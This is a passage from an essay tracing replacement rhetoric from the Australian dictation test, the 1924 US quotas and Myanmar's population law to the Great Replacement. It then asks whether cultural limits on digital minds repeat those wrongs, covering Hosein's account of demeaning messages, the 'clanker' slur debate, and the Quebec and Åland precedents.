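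Documenting Democracy, an Australian government archive of founding documents, reports that officers gave the dictation test 805 times in 1902–03 and 46 people passed. From 1904 to 1909 they gave it 554 times and six people passed. Nobody passed after that, although the law remained in force until 1958. In 1905 Parliament changed the wording for the test's language from "European" to "prescribed" to make it less offensive to the Japanese. From 1932 officers could give the test as often as they liked during a person's first five years in the country, so they could keep testing a migrant who had found work and made friends until he failed and the government deported him.

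While the bill was still before Parliament, Senator McGregor said that it would not work if officials administered it honestly, and that if they did not, they would be involved in "a piece of gross chicanery". *The Dictation Test*, an article on Chinese-Australian history that quotes him, concludes that Australia chose the chicanery. In the same year, Parliament passed a separate law to remove the Pacific Islanders who had worked on Queensland's sugar plantations, and the government later deported several thousand of them.

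David Miller rejects racial selection and would condemn all this. But he thinks states may favour applicants who speak the national language, and the Australian test looked a little like such a rule on paper. A government that wants to select immigrants by ancestry can easily find a cultural test that has that effect.

### How Grant and Stoddard turned birth rates into a theory

By the 1910s most immigrants to the United States were coming from southern and eastern Europe. Madison Grant, a New York lawyer and conservationist, argued in *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916) that they were dangerous. He divided Europeans into Nordic, Alpine and Mediterranean races and credited the Nordics with most of what he admired in civilisation. He thought that each race inherited its character, and that schooling therefore could not turn a Sicilian child into the kind of American he wanted.

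Grant believed that Americans of old colonial families were having fewer children because they refused to raise families in competition with immigrants who accepted lower wages and worse housing. On his account, each immigrant took the place of an American who would otherwise have been born. This explanation does not fit the facts well. American birth rates had been falling since about 1800, long before many Italians or Poles arrived, and birth rates also fell early in France.

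Grant's way of counting also made displacement certain, because he held that the children of a mixed marriage belong to whichever parent's race he considered lower. If a Boston Protestant married a Jewish woman and they had four children, Grant would count four Jews and no Nordics, even if all four grew up Protestant. Intermarriage is normally a sign that two groups are merging, but Grant counted it as a loss for the group he ranked higher.

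Lothrop Stoddard, who had a doctorate in history from Harvard, applied the argument to the whole world in *The Rising Tide of Color Against White World-Supremacy* (1920), for which Grant wrote an introduction. Stoddard estimated that the white population doubled every 80 years, the populations he called yellow and brown every 60, and the Black population every 40. At those rates, the first group would grow 8-fold in 240 years, the second 16-fold and the third 64-fold.

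The multiplication is correct, but Stoddard had no good reason to expect these rates to continue. Birth rates tend to fall as fewer children die and more girls go to school, and they have since fallen sharply across most of Asia. He also had little idea what the rates were at the time, because nobody had reliably counted the people of China or most of Africa. His figures looked like a forecast, and readers who already feared the conclusion had little reason to check them.

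Grant also had influence in Congress. He advised Albert Johnson, who chaired the House immigration committee and gave his name to the Immigration Act of 1924.

### The quotas of 1924

Congress had already introduced temporary quotas in 1921. According to *Immigration Act*, by the U.S. State Department's Office of the Historian, these limited immigrants of each nationality to 3% of that nationality's U.S. population in the 1910 census. The 1924 Act lowered the rate to 2% and used the 1890 census instead, according to SUNY Ulster's *Summary of 1920s Quota Laws*.

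The earlier census mattered because the makeup of the immigrant population had changed so much since. The Migration Policy Institute, an American research organisation, reports that eastern and southern Europeans made up 16% of the foreign-born in 1900 and 41% by 1920. Nate Barksdale, writing for the History Channel's website, says Congress used the 1890 census because it was the last one before that shift.

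Italy's US immigration quota fell from 42,057 to 3,845, according to Université Lyon 2's *Immigration Act 1924*. Congress set each quota as a percentage of the number of Italian-born residents.

| Rule | Italian-born residents counted | Rate | Yearly quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 law (1910 census) | about 1,402,000 | 3% | 42,057 |
| Lower rate only (1910 census), never adopted | about 1,402,000 | 2% | about 28,000 |
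| 1924 law (1890 census) | about 192,000 | 2% | 3,845 |

The lower rate alone would have cut Italy's quota by a third. The change of census removed another 24,000 places, bringing the total cut to 91%. An average of 200,000 Italians a year had entered the country in the first decade of the century, according to History Matters, a teaching project at George Mason University. Germany, whose emigrants had mostly come earlier, received 51,227 places. The Act cut the quotas for northern and western Europe by 29% and those for southern and eastern Europe by 87%.

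In the US Immigration Act of 1924, Congress could choose which nations to favour by choosing which year's census to base the quotas on. The formula still looked impartial because the same 2% applied to everyone. The Act also barred almost all immigrants from Japan and the rest of Asia but set no quota for Mexico or Canada, so keeping the total down cannot have been its only aim.

A permanent formula replaced this one in 1929. It divided about 150,000 places according to the national origins of the whole American population, not just the foreign-born. But the Act excluded Native Americans and the descendants of slaves and of Asian immigrants from the calculation. A Black family that had lived in Virginia since 1700 therefore did not count as part of the population whose origins the law was meant to preserve.

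In 1939 the liner *St Louis* reached the coast of Florida with more than 900 passengers, almost all of them Jewish refugees from Germany whom Cuba had turned away. Many were on the waiting list for an American visa, but the German quota was full and the United States would not let the passengers land. The ship went back to Europe, where 254 of them died in the Holocaust.

### Myanmar's population law and the Rohingya

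Majorities that are not white have also feared replacement. About nine in ten people in Myanmar are Buddhists, yet in the 2010s an influential movement of nationalist monks, known as Ma Ba Tha, warned that Muslims would take over. The movement was especially hostile to the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim people in the western state of Rakhine. Census figures did not support the warning. Muslims made up 3.9% of the population in 1983 and an estimated 4.3% in 2014, including the Rohingya whom census-takers had refused to record under that name.

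Human Rights Watch's *Burma* (2015) says Ma Ba Tha collected more than a million signatures for a bill to control population growth, while its senior members preached against Muslims and called them "mad dogs". President Thein Sein signed the bill on 23 May 2015. Equal Rights Trust's *Myanmar Enacts Discriminatory Population Control Law, Further Threatening the Rohingya* (2015) says the law was one of four for the "protection of race and religion". It let the government limit how often women in chosen areas could give birth. Myanmar's parliament, the Pyidaungsu Hluttaw, passed it as the *Law for Health Care Relating to Control of Population Growth* (2015), which required mothers to wait 36 months between births, according to a summary on Refworld, the United Nations refugee agency's document collection.

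Defenders of the law called it a health measure and said that the World Health Organization also recommended about three years between births. That is reasonable advice for a mother, but it is very different from a rule that a government can impose on one district and not the next. In a press report reproduced in CPPS UGM's *Burma's birth control law exposes Buddhist fear of Muslim minority*, Ashin Wirathu, the best known of the nationalist monks, said openly that the bill could stop the Rohingya, who were "trying to seize control". He called them Bengalis, as if they were foreigners.

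Myanmar's 1982 citizenship law in effect made the Rohingya foreigners, though many of their families had lived in the country for generations. It gave full citizenship mainly to the "national races" that the state considered to have lived there before 1823, and it left the Rohingya off the list. Officials in northern Rakhine also restricted Rohingya couples to two children well before 2015.

Thousands of Rohingya were already fleeing by boat when the United Nations published *Myanmar* (2015), four days after the president signed the population law. In that statement Yanghee Lee, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, said the law sent them "precisely the wrong signal". Two years later Rohingya militants attacked police posts, and the army responded by burning hundreds of villages and killing thousands of people. More than 700,000 Rohingya escaped to Bangladesh. The army could have done this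 without a law about birth spacing, and the law probably did not cause it. But for years monks and officials had been telling the public that Rohingya children were a threat to the nation, which made it easier to present the expulsion as self-defence.

### The "Great Replacement" and the attacks

The French writer Renaud Camus gave the fear its current name in his 2011 book, *Le Grand Remplacement*. He claimed that people from Africa and the Middle East were replacing the native people of France and the rest of Europe. He blamed elites who, in his view, regard human beings as interchangeable. Immigrants then made up less than 9% of the French population, including those from Portugal and Italy. Camus distrusts such statistics and thinks people need only look around them, which makes his claim very hard to disprove. He has said that he opposes violence.

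Others turned Renaud Camus's complaint about elites into a story about a secret plan, and many said Jews were behind it. White nationalists marching through Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017 chanted "Jews will not replace us." The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The 'Great Replacement'* (2019) discusses the theory's potential to inspire violence under the themes of conspiracy, dystopia, impurity and existential threat.

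Believers often cite a United Nations report as proof of the plan. *Replacement Migration*, published by the UN's population division in 2000, covered eight countries with low birth rates, along with Europe and the European Union. It calculated how many immigrants each would need between 1995 and 2050 to prevent a fall in its total population, its working-age population, or its ratio of working-age people to old people. The European Union would have needed about 47 million immigrants to maintain its total population and about 674 million to maintain the ratio. South Korea would have needed 5.1 billion to maintain its ratio, which is most of the human race.

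That last number was meant to show that immigration could not realistically stop a population from ageing, not to propose immigration on that scale. Countries would have to consider other measures, such as later retirement. "Replacement" was an ordinary term in demography, where the replacement rate is the number of births that keeps a population level. Believers generally quote the paper's title and leave out its conclusion.

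In March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. That August, another killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, targeting Hispanics. In May 2022, a third killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Each had invoked the replacement idea to explain what he was about to do. Inquisitr's *Why Do Millions of Americans Believe They’re Being ‘Replaced’?* adds the 2018 attack on a Pittsburgh synagogue, in which 11 people died.

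Stricter border controls would not have satisfied the attackers, because they regarded even citizens and long-established communities as invaders. Most of the dead in El Paso were American citizens, in a city that was once part of Mexico. Black Americans were also targeted, though Black families have lived in America since the seventeenth century, longer than most white families have.

### Belief in replacement and support for violence

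The few murderers might have seized on any idea, but surveys also link belief in replacement to support for violence among ordinary Americans. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist at the University of Miami, and his colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 2,001 Americans in 2022. They found that believers were more likely to support violence and tended to have antisocial traits, as PsyPost's *Belief in white replacement conspiracy linked to anti-social traits and violence risk* reports. In a 2021 survey of about a thousand American adults, the political scientist Robert Pape found that believers were nearly four times as likely as other people to support removing the president by force, regardless of their other views.

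Surveys like these cannot show that the belief causes the violence, since people who already feel violent towards immigrants may look for a theory that excuses them. The psychologist Daniel Jolley thinks hardship comes first. He and his colleagues began by surveying 984 adults in the United Kingdom and Ireland, as described in PsyPost's *Worsening economic conditions fuel anti-immigrant conspiracy beliefs and support for violence*. The researchers suggest that people who have money troubles and feel that society is breaking down become more willing to believe in plots involving immigrants, and that this can develop into violent intentions.

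In an experiment and two correlational studies, psychologists working in Denmark and Norway linked the perception of replacement to violent intentions, hostility to Muslims and support for persecuting them. The link was mediated by symbolic threat, the fear that outsiders endanger a group's values and way of life, as opposed to its jobs or safety. This result is uncomfortable for anyone who defends limits on cultural grounds, because it suggests that the fear of losing a culture is part of what makes replacement rhetoric dangerous. It doesn't follow that most people who worry about their culture want to hurt anyone.

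In February 2026 the American polling organisation PRRI asked 5,479 adults whether immigrants are "invading our country and replacing our cultural and ethnic background". A third agreed, including 66% of Republicans, 28% of independents and 10% of Democrats (*Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration*, 2026). Overall agreement was down slightly from 36% in 2019 and a peak of 38% in 2023. The question combines culture with ethnicity, so someone who cares only about keeping English as the common language has no good way to answer it.

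The following month, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 1,000 Americans, with separate questions about lost influence and a plot to replace people. Salon's *Watching Fox News increases belief in "Great Replacement" hokum* (2026), their article on the poll, reports that 36% thought native-born Americans were losing economic, political and cultural influence because of immigration. Fewer, 26%, believed that someone was secretly working to replace "real Americans" with immigrants, though that is still a large share for a claim with no evidence. Evidently many people believe that immigration is reducing native-born Americans' influence without believing in a secret plan.

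The same researchers followed more than 500 white Americans over time. Those who watched more Fox News became more likely to adopt the theory, even though Fox viewers were already more sympathetic to it than other white Americans. This suggests that people learn the fear partly from broadcasters and politicians, not only from seeing who lives near them.

### Official use of the language since 2022

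In May 2022, two days after the murders in Buffalo, Viktor Orbán addressed the Hungarian parliament at the start of a new term as prime minister. He said there was a programme to replace Europe's missing Christian children with adults from other civilisations, and called it a form of suicide. Few heads of government in the European Union have stated the replacement theory so plainly.

A newer word is "remigration", which ordinarily means going back. The Global Project Against Hate and Extremism's *What Is “Remigration”?* (2026) traces its political meaning to white supremacists, especially the Austrian activist Martin Sellner, and says that Alternative for Germany made the term respectable. That party has been the largest opposition group in the German parliament since 2025. NPR's *What was Gregory Bovino doing at a 'remigration' conference in Portugal?* (2026) reports that Sellner wants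 to expel most people of colour from Europe, including permanent residents and citizens. Bovino had led immigration raids in American cities as a Border Patrol commander. He spoke at Sellner's conference in Porto in May 2026, a few months after leaving the government. He told Sellner that they were "on the same sheet of music".

The United States government has officially adopted the word "remigration". The State Department announced an Office of Remigration to its staff in June 2025, although senior officials had objected to the name and shown its acting head an article on the term's racist origins. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon's Dictionary Comeback Blows Up in Her Face* takes this account from a *Washington Post* investigation. A White House spokesperson told the *Post* that "remigrate" literally means to migrate back, and that the government was only returning illegal immigrants to the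 countries they came from. She linked to a dictionary, and one of its definitions was the forcible return of immigrants, often with their descendants.

Her explanation doesn't fit what the office has done. The New Republic's *Stephen Miller’s MAGA Terror Campaign Exposed by Damning New Leaks*, an opinion piece based on the same investigation, reports that the administration has authorised or pledged more than $400 million for agreements with over 30 countries to accept people the United States cannot send home. Many of the deportees have never had any connection with the country that receives them. A federal court has ruled that such deportations violate due process, though the government may still win on appeal.

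In October 2026 Stephen Miller, a longtime senior adviser to President Trump, boasted in a post that no other Western government had successfully adopted a large-scale remigration programme. *The European Roots of Stephen Miller’s Far-Right “Remigration” Agenda* (Joscelyn, 2026) treats the post as proof that a white nationalist idea has become official policy. The administration denies that its policy has such origins, and deporting people who have no right to stay is not in itself ethnic cleansing. But a government that only wanted to enforce its visa rules could have used the word "deportation", and the administration's own officials had warned it about the word "remigration".

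### Features that recur

Four features recur in these cases, though not every case has all of them.

- **Inflated numbers.** People who warn of replacement usually exaggerate how many newcomers there are or how fast they are multiplying. A banner at a Washington baseball game in May 2026 advertised a website that wanted to deport 100 million people, as the Massachusetts researchers report. The entire foreign-born population of the United States is only about half that. Ordinary people overestimate too. When the economists Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva asked Americans what share of the population were legal immigrants, the average guess was 36% and the true figure about 10%. The 1920s are a partial exception, because the sources of immigration really had changed, and quickly.

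- **An imagined plot.** The American and Australian laws did not depend on one, since their supporters thought that ordinary migration was threatening enough. Wirathu and the followers of Camus added an enemy who intends the change. A plot turns neighbours into agents of an attack, and it protects the theory from evidence, because a believer can dismiss any official figure as part of the deception.

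- **Membership by descent.** If ancestry decides who belongs, newcomers can never finish arriving. Their grandchildren still count towards the supposed invasion, even if they speak nothing but the national language. A culture that people can learn does not have this difficulty, since every newcomer who learns it adds to the number of people who keep it going.

- **Harm to people already resident.** Most of these measures claimed to be about people who wanted to come. Even the 1924 quotas, which mainly affected Europeans who had not yet left home, divided families in the United States, because an Italian in Boston who had not become a citizen had to wait for a place in the quota before his wife could join him. Chae Chan Ping had lived in San Francisco for twelve years, and the people who died in Buffalo were shopping for groceries in their own neighbourhood.

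## Whether that history discredits cultural limits on digital minds

Proposals to limit digital minds for the sake of a culture have disreputable precedents. Campaigners against the Chinese in America, Asians in Australia and the Rohingya in Myanmar all used cultural arguments to exclude people they disliked for their ancestry. An opponent of limits can fairly say that the public should now presume any new cultural argument is a cover for prejudice unless whoever makes it proves otherwise.

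The opponent can add that contempt is a habit, and that people who practise it on machines may later direct it at beings that matter. Nobody will announce when a system first acquires morally weighty interests. People who grew up jeering at their household assistants would be poor judges of an assistant's request not to be deleted.

Defenders of limits reply that an argument does not become false because bad people have used it. Myanmar's government used birth spacing against the Rohingya, and waiting three years between births is still sensible medical advice. They are right about that, but a legislature also has to decide whom to believe. Anyone can check library records to see whether Icelandic children borrow half as many Icelandic books as they did five years ago, so the motives of a minister who says so hardly matter. But people would have only his word that the nation is losing its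 soul, and the history gives them good reason not to accept it.

The presumption also depends on which cases one counts, since a history of replacement rhetoric naturally consists of cases that ended badly. Governments have also used cultural arguments to justify funding orchestras and opening Welsh-speaking schools, which did little harm. Cultural arguments in general therefore deserve no special suspicion, but arguments for keeping a population small have a much worse record, and the cultural argument for capping the number of digital minds is one of them.

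Australia hid its colour bar behind a dictation test because an open one would have offended Japan. People who hate chatbots, however, can say so publicly without a pretext, so a cultural argument against digital minds is less likely to conceal that hatred than some other motive, such as songwriters' wish for less competition. It could also conceal hostility to human beings. If a government restricted Turkish-speaking systems in the name of national culture, the restriction might harm Turkish pensioners who use them to fill in forms.

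### Hosein on what was wrong with racial selection

Whether a cap on digital minds would repeat the wrong of the old immigration laws depends on what that wrong was. The philosopher Adam Hosein, in *Where Are You Really From?*, considers two familiar answers and finds both inadequate. Michael Walzer objected that white Australians were keeping a vast territory to themselves while poor people nearby could have used it. That reasoning would permit a whites-only policy in a country as small as Ireland, which Hosein thinks is plainly wrong. David Miller objected that race has no connection with anything that matters to a society. Hosein answers that a pointless rule isn't necessarily unjust. If the United States needed doctors but gave most of its green cards to engineers because American doctors had lobbied against competition, that would be foolish, but he doesn't think it would wrong the foreign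 doctors. Miller could reply that it would wrong them a little, since he thinks a state owes applicants a serious reason, but he would still have to explain why a colour bar is so much worse.

Hosein thinks the difference lies in what the state tells people. Through the White Australia policy, the state told Asians that they were too debased to mix with Australians. Hosein calls this a demeaning message, and nobody may treat another person that way. A state can also send its own members an exclusionary message, that they belong less than others do. A private citizen who hands out leaflets recommending Islam does nothing wrong, but a government that did the same would be telling non-Muslims that they were not full members of the country.

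An immigration rule can send such a message to people who are not trying to immigrate. For decades after the Second World War, West Germany let people of German ancestry in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union "return" and easily become citizens, even if their families had left long before. Hosein argues that this signalled to the country's large Turkish community that the state tolerated them but existed mainly for somebody else, even though the policy did not imply that other peoples were inferior. Spain gave Latin Americans similar privileges, and he thinks this insulted Moroccans already living in Spain.

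Governments seldom state such messages openly, so Hosein looks for the most plausible reason for a policy, given its content and the circumstances in which the state adopted it. A public museum that hangs a medieval crucifixion probably wants visitors to enjoy the painting, while a government that puts a large cross outside a courthouse probably wants to promote Christianity. West Germany at first claimed that it was helping people in danger, but this cannot have been its main reason, because ethnic Germans did not have to show that they were in danger and refugees who were not German were not treated as leniently.

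Hosein applies the same method to Quebec, which prefers immigrants who speak French. Kymlicka defends the policy because anyone can learn French. Hosein replies that many Quebeckers want French to survive because their ancestors spoke it, so the province still sides with those ancestors' descendants. He accepts that a state may favour a language to help people communicate and newcomers find their way around, but not to promote an identity that some of its members reject. His inference from ancestry is the most doubtful part of his argument, since people can love a language because their grandparents spoke it and still be delighted when a Haitian neighbour speaks it too.

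### Whom a limit on digital minds would insult

If a state caps the creation of digital minds before any exist, it insults no digital mind, because there are none to insult. A cap could also never insult machines that have no interests. But on Hosein's account, an insult can be wrong without hurting anyone's feelings. So if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a system could be a person without feeling anything, a state could wrong such a person by treating it as a lesser member.

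Human beings could also find the same cap insulting from the start. If Denmark adopted one "to preserve the culture our forefathers made", that wording would leave out the forefathers of a Danish nurse whose parents came from Turkey. The government could avoid this, while keeping the limit at the same number, by saying that the people who live in Denmark, wherever their families came from, want to keep writing most of what they read.

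Once digital minds live in a society, they are in much the same position as the Turkish community in Germany. Cultural reasons for limiting their numbers are harder to give politely than practical ones. If a state says it will license no more digital minds because it cannot supply the electricity, those already there could accept this without thinking less of themselves. If it says that more of them would spoil the country's music, a digital neighbour who has played in the local band for ten years learns that the state regards her as a nuisance it has put up with. A state might still say that it wants young humans to have a chance to learn an instrument with others, which does not imply that the digital musician plays badly or belongs elsewhere.

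A law passed now could still be in force when the first digital citizens read it, just as Chinese Americans could read in the 1882 Act that the arrival of Chinese labourers endangered good order. Legislators would therefore do well to include only reasons they would be willing to read aloud to those citizens. They could also set an expiry date, so that their successors have to justify the law again to whoever is there by then.

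### The recurring features, applied to digital minds

People who warned of replacement usually exaggerated the numbers. Digital minds could copy themselves, so their population might grow faster than any human group ever has, and people could warn of that growth without inventing figures. Someone dishonest could still present one busy model as millions of invaders by counting every conversation as a separate mind. Even accurate figures don't make a policy just, as the American immigration quotas of 1924 showed.

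Well-known companies build and advertise these systems, so a critic does not have to imagine a plot. The critic can name the firm that sells digital companions to teenagers and look up its prices. The criticism starts to resemble a conspiracy theory when the critic attributes a single purpose to all the systems, or treats every denial by a company as further proof. It also matters whom the critic blames, because a family that becomes attached to a digital companion is not taking part in the firm's business plan, just as an Italian labourer in 1910 was not taking part in a scheme against Boston.

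The question of who can belong is the most dangerous point. If nothing that runs on silicon can ever belong, digital minds are in the position where Grant put Sicilian children when he claimed that no amount of schooling could make them American. Substrate, the material a mind runs on, may be more informative than ancestry ever was. If biological naturalists are right, it determines whether a system is conscious, and a digital substrate also makes copying possible. But a state worried about copying can restrict it. If a digital mind could not be copied and had spent twenty years in a village choir, its neighbours would have no cultural reason to exclude it because of its substrate.

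Grant's way of counting the children of mixed marriages could also return. A critic who counts every song that a Dane wrote with a digital partner as a loss to Danish music will conclude that Danish music is disappearing, no matter how many Danes are singing.

Most of the historical measures also harmed people who already lived in the country. A cap on making new digital minds would leave existing ones running, but that difference might not last. In the Chinese cases, the power to exclude became a power to deport within four years. If a parliament accepts that digital minds damage a culture simply by being numerous, someone will sooner or later propose switching some of them off. The parliament could protect existing minds by guaranteeing, in the same law as the cap, that they may keep running.

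### Calling AI systems immigrants

At present the comparison with immigration is more likely to hurt human immigrants than digital minds. Someone who heard Harari's talk in Davos may remember the threat and forget that he doubted the usual complaints were true of all human immigrants. The comparison also puts a nurse from Manila in the same category as software that, on Harari's account, has no mind. The linguist Emily Bender (2024) argues that producing and promoting AI already dehumanises people in many ways, and the comparison could easily be another. Hosein's stricter rule for governments doesn't apply to Harari, who is a private speaker, but it would apply to a minister who used the same phrase.

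Research on automation gives some reason to worry. *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In survey data from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation viewed immigrants more negatively. Further studies, some of them experiments, linked this worry to support for restrictive immigration policies, apparently because it made people feel that outsiders threatened their livelihoods and way of life. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, participants chose which workers to lay off. Those who thought automation was the cause chose a larger share of immigrants than those who thought the company was restructuring. A survey experiment in the conference paper *Let Man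 Have Dominion* similarly found that people who felt automation threatened their status became more willing to restrict both immigration and technology.

Other work complicates this. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told people how many jobs automation might destroy, to see whether they would stop blaming immigration and trade. Their views did not change in any of three studies, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Perhaps information about machines has little effect unless it also makes people feel threatened. *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced* (2020) even raises a hopeful possibility in its title. People who compare themselves with robots might notice how much they have in common with foreigners.

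All this research predates the everyday use of chatbots. It also concerns fear of automation, which a speaker can arouse without mentioning immigrants. To isolate the effect of comparing AI to immigrants, researchers could describe the same systems as "AI immigrants" to one group and "AI programs" to another, then ask both groups about human immigration. The evidence on automation makes harm plausible enough to justify some care with the comparison, and speakers who are worried about chatbots lose little by avoiding it.

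### The dispute over "clanker"

The insult "clanker" became familiar through Star Wars, where soldiers use it for the enemy's noisy battle droids. In 2025 it spread across social media as a word for chatbots and delivery robots. US Senator Ruben Gallego used it to promote a bill that would let callers avoid automated customer service.

Comedians on TikTok began to act out a future in which people are openly bigoted towards robots. According to Know Your Meme (2025), most of the jokes were mild, and they often featured parents whose child brings home an AI lover. Harari raised the same situation in Davos months later. Other jokes borrowed from real racism. "George Droid" puns on the name of George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis policeman murdered in 2020, and "wireback" imitates a slur against Mexican immigrants. Student Life's *Clanker* (2025), an opinion piece in a student newspaper, adds "shutdown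 town", after the "sundown towns" that kept Black Americans out.

Critics suspect that the robots are an excuse for racist jokes. Salon (2025) quotes a social media user who thought the joke let white people "almost say slurs with plausible deniability". The linguist Adam Aleksic told Rolling Stone India that early jokes in a Star Wars forum were a clear analogy to the most notorious slur against Black people, including one about a droid that gives humans a "pass" to use the word. A column in Prospect compares the videos' format and tone to those of racist and misogynist memes. Defenders answer that a machine cannot be hurt and that the real target is the companies. Not all of the comedians are white, and a young Black man made one sketch that had more than 7.7 million views when Michigan Public (2025) reported on the trend. A sketch about bigotry may also be mocking the bigots.

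Both sides can be right, because the jokes work differently. "Clanker" makes sense to anyone who knows that robots clank. "Wireback" is funny only to someone who knows the original slur, so it brings a Mexican immigrant to mind even when the speaker is talking about a machine.

Most writing on this is commentary, but for his master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, Tanel Mütt (2026) analysed 20 press articles and 118 arguments on Reddit. He found that some people did use insults for AI as substitutes for racist slurs, and that many others objected. One Reddit user feared that the jokes would escalate into slogans about replacement and extermination like those of the Nazis. Another said that calling "clanker" a slur degraded people who face real ones. People had also begun to use the insults against humans. "Cogsucker", originally a word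 for AI, now mostly means a person who has a relationship with an AI. Mütt chose discussions in which people argued about the words, so his thesis does not show how common the racist uses are or whether they change anyone's attitudes.

The argument about habits of contempt came up repeatedly in those discussions, and Mütt notes that hardly anyone answered it in detail. Its fullest version is that people who use such words train themselves in contempt, that the contempt spreads to the rest of their lives, and that this is wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Whether the contempt spreads is a question for psychologists.

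*How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) offers a little evidence from an experiment at the University of Zurich. The researchers asked American employees with supervisory jobs to work with ChatGPT on a public statement for a toy company in trouble. They told some participants to praise its drafts, some to blame it and say it should be ashamed, some to express anger and some to stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten an important product test. Emails from people who had blamed ChatGPT were rated more hostile on average than emails from those who had praised it (2.08 versus 1.21).

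The result fits the worry about habits, but Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between the people who blamed ChatGPT and those who stayed neutral. Perhaps praising it made people kinder and blaming it had no effect. The experiment also involved only one short session and 151 emails, and scolding a program for a bad draft differs from despising a whole kind of being. Some evidence suggests that prejudice can carry over in the other direction, from humans to machines. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports studies in which people projected racial biases onto humanoid robots, although researchers disagree about whether this happens outside the laboratory.

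The mockery may also have an unintended effect. Michigan Public's report points out that someone who uses a slur for robots is treating them as a group of people. If digital minds ever acquire interests, the public may already be used to thinking of them as a people, but one that it is normal to despise.

### A test in five questions

Hosein's method of looking for the reason that best fits a policy suggests how to tell a cultural claim about digital minds from replacement rhetoric. A listener can ask:

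1. Would the speaker resist the same cultural change if humans caused it?
2. Can other people check the numbers and the way the speaker counted?
3. Does the speaker hold particular people responsible for particular decisions, or blame a common plan among the newcomers and their friends?
4. Could a digital mind ever come to belong through anything it learned or did?
5. Could the speaker explain the limit, without insult, to everyone who already lives in the society, including immigrants and any digital minds?

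Two invented statements show how to apply the questions. In the first, a teachers' union says: "Digital tutors now fill 4,000 of our 10,000 teaching posts. Parliament should license no more than 500 new ones a year until we know whether pupils still learn our songs and stories. We objected just as strongly when the ministry tried to replace us with recorded lessons from the capital."

The union passes these tests because it opposed a similar change when humans were behind it, anyone can check its figures against the payroll, and it addresses the people who grant the licences. A digital tutor who taught the local songs would be doing what the union wants, and the union's statement doesn't treat digital tutors as lesser members of staff. The union might still be wrong, since teachers have jobs to protect and pupils might end up knowing more songs than before.

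In the second statement, a politician says: "Our ancestors made this culture and left it to us. Now millions of machines are taking our place, like the others who came before them, and our leaders want it that way. A machine could recite our poems for a hundred years and never be one of us. We should stop making them and switch off the ones we have."

The politician doesn't name any change that he would object to if his own people had caused it. He doesn't explain what he counted to reach "millions", and he hints at a plan but doesn't identify any decision that someone made. He wouldn't accept that a digital mind belonged even after a hundred years of poetry, and he wants to delete those that exist. By "the others who came before them" he presumably means human immigrants, who would be right to feel insulted whether or not machines can feel insulted.

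Many real speakers will fall between the two. A novelist might be content for her neighbours to read American novels all year but object to their reading novels by digital minds. She would then fail the first question. She may have a good answer, for example that an American novelist also had a childhood and will also die, and that she reads novels to learn how other people cope with that. If her only answer is that the digital novelist is a machine, she has not given a cultural reason.

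## Small peoples that restrict entry, and whether humanity resembles them

Many people who distrust replacement rhetoric still accept that some communities may turn newcomers away, or stop them from buying land, to protect a culture. The communities they have in mind are nearly always small. Quebec, the largest of the familiar examples, has about nine million people on a continent where most business happens in English. American Samoa has about 50,000 people, the Åland Islands about 30,000, and Kahnawà:ke, a Mohawk community across the St Lawrence from Montreal, about 8,000. These places are the best starting point in the search for a respectable precedent for limiting digital minds on cultural grounds.

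### Quebec's preference for French speakers

Quebec, which Miller used as an example, sets its own immigration levels under an accord with the federal government, which takes them into account in its national plan. In November 2025 the province announced that it would admit 45,000 permanent residents a year, down from the 61,000 it expected in 2025. It had considered admitting as few as 25,000, according to the Canadian Press's *Quebec government cuts immigration targets for permanent residents* (2025). It also wants nearly 80% of these immigrants to have intermediate French by 2029, compared with 50% in 2019.

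Quebec is therefore both cutting immigration and selecting immigrants by language, and the selection probably does more for French. If the province kept admitting 61,000 people a year and only half of them knew French, as in 2019, it would gain 30,500 residents a year who don't know French. Cutting the total to 45,000 would lower that figure to 22,500. Keeping the total at 61,000 but raising the French-speaking share to 76%, which CIC News (2025) reports as the target for 2026, would lower it to about 14,600. Doing both would lower it to 10,800, so selection alone would achieve about four fifths of the combined reduction.

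A government can select only some human immigrants by language. Quebec's plan for 2026 includes about 10,000 relatives of people already there and between 5,500 and 6,000 refugees, and a decent government does not send a refugee away for not speaking French. Even if every economic immigrant spoke French, a third of the others would also have to speak it for the province to reach 76% French speakers among its immigrants. A government could select digital minds by language more easily, because most systems could learn the language before they started work.

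Permanent residents are also a minority of those who arrive. For 2026, Quebec set ceilings of 55,700 temporary workers and 68,500 foreign students. The government has added a spoken-French requirement to its temporary worker programme and extended a freeze on some applications in Montreal and Laval until the end of 2026. It attributes the freeze partly to the slow economy, so not every limit in Quebec is there to protect French.

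The best-known recent court case about Quebec's immigration powers concerned procedure and did not change the province's preference for French speakers. In 2019 the government stopped processing about 18,000 old applications, and an association of immigration lawyers won a temporary order making it resume. The National Assembly then passed a law cancelling the undecided applications.

### Land in Åland and American Samoa

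Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile* explains that the land rules of Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands belonging to Finland, do not stop anyone from settling there. Newcomers lack the right of domicile, a kind of regional citizenship. Without it, they need an exemption from the islands' government to own real estate or run a business, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *The special status of the Åland Islands*. Children get the right at birth if either parent has it. A Finnish citizen who moves to Åland can apply after five years if she knows enough Swedish, and an islander who lives elsewhere for more than five years loses the right.

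A state could copy most of this for digital minds. It could admit them freely but reserve some positions for those who had lived there for five years and taken part in local life in the local language. This would not cap the number of digital minds, and eligibility for the positions would not depend on ancestry or substrate.

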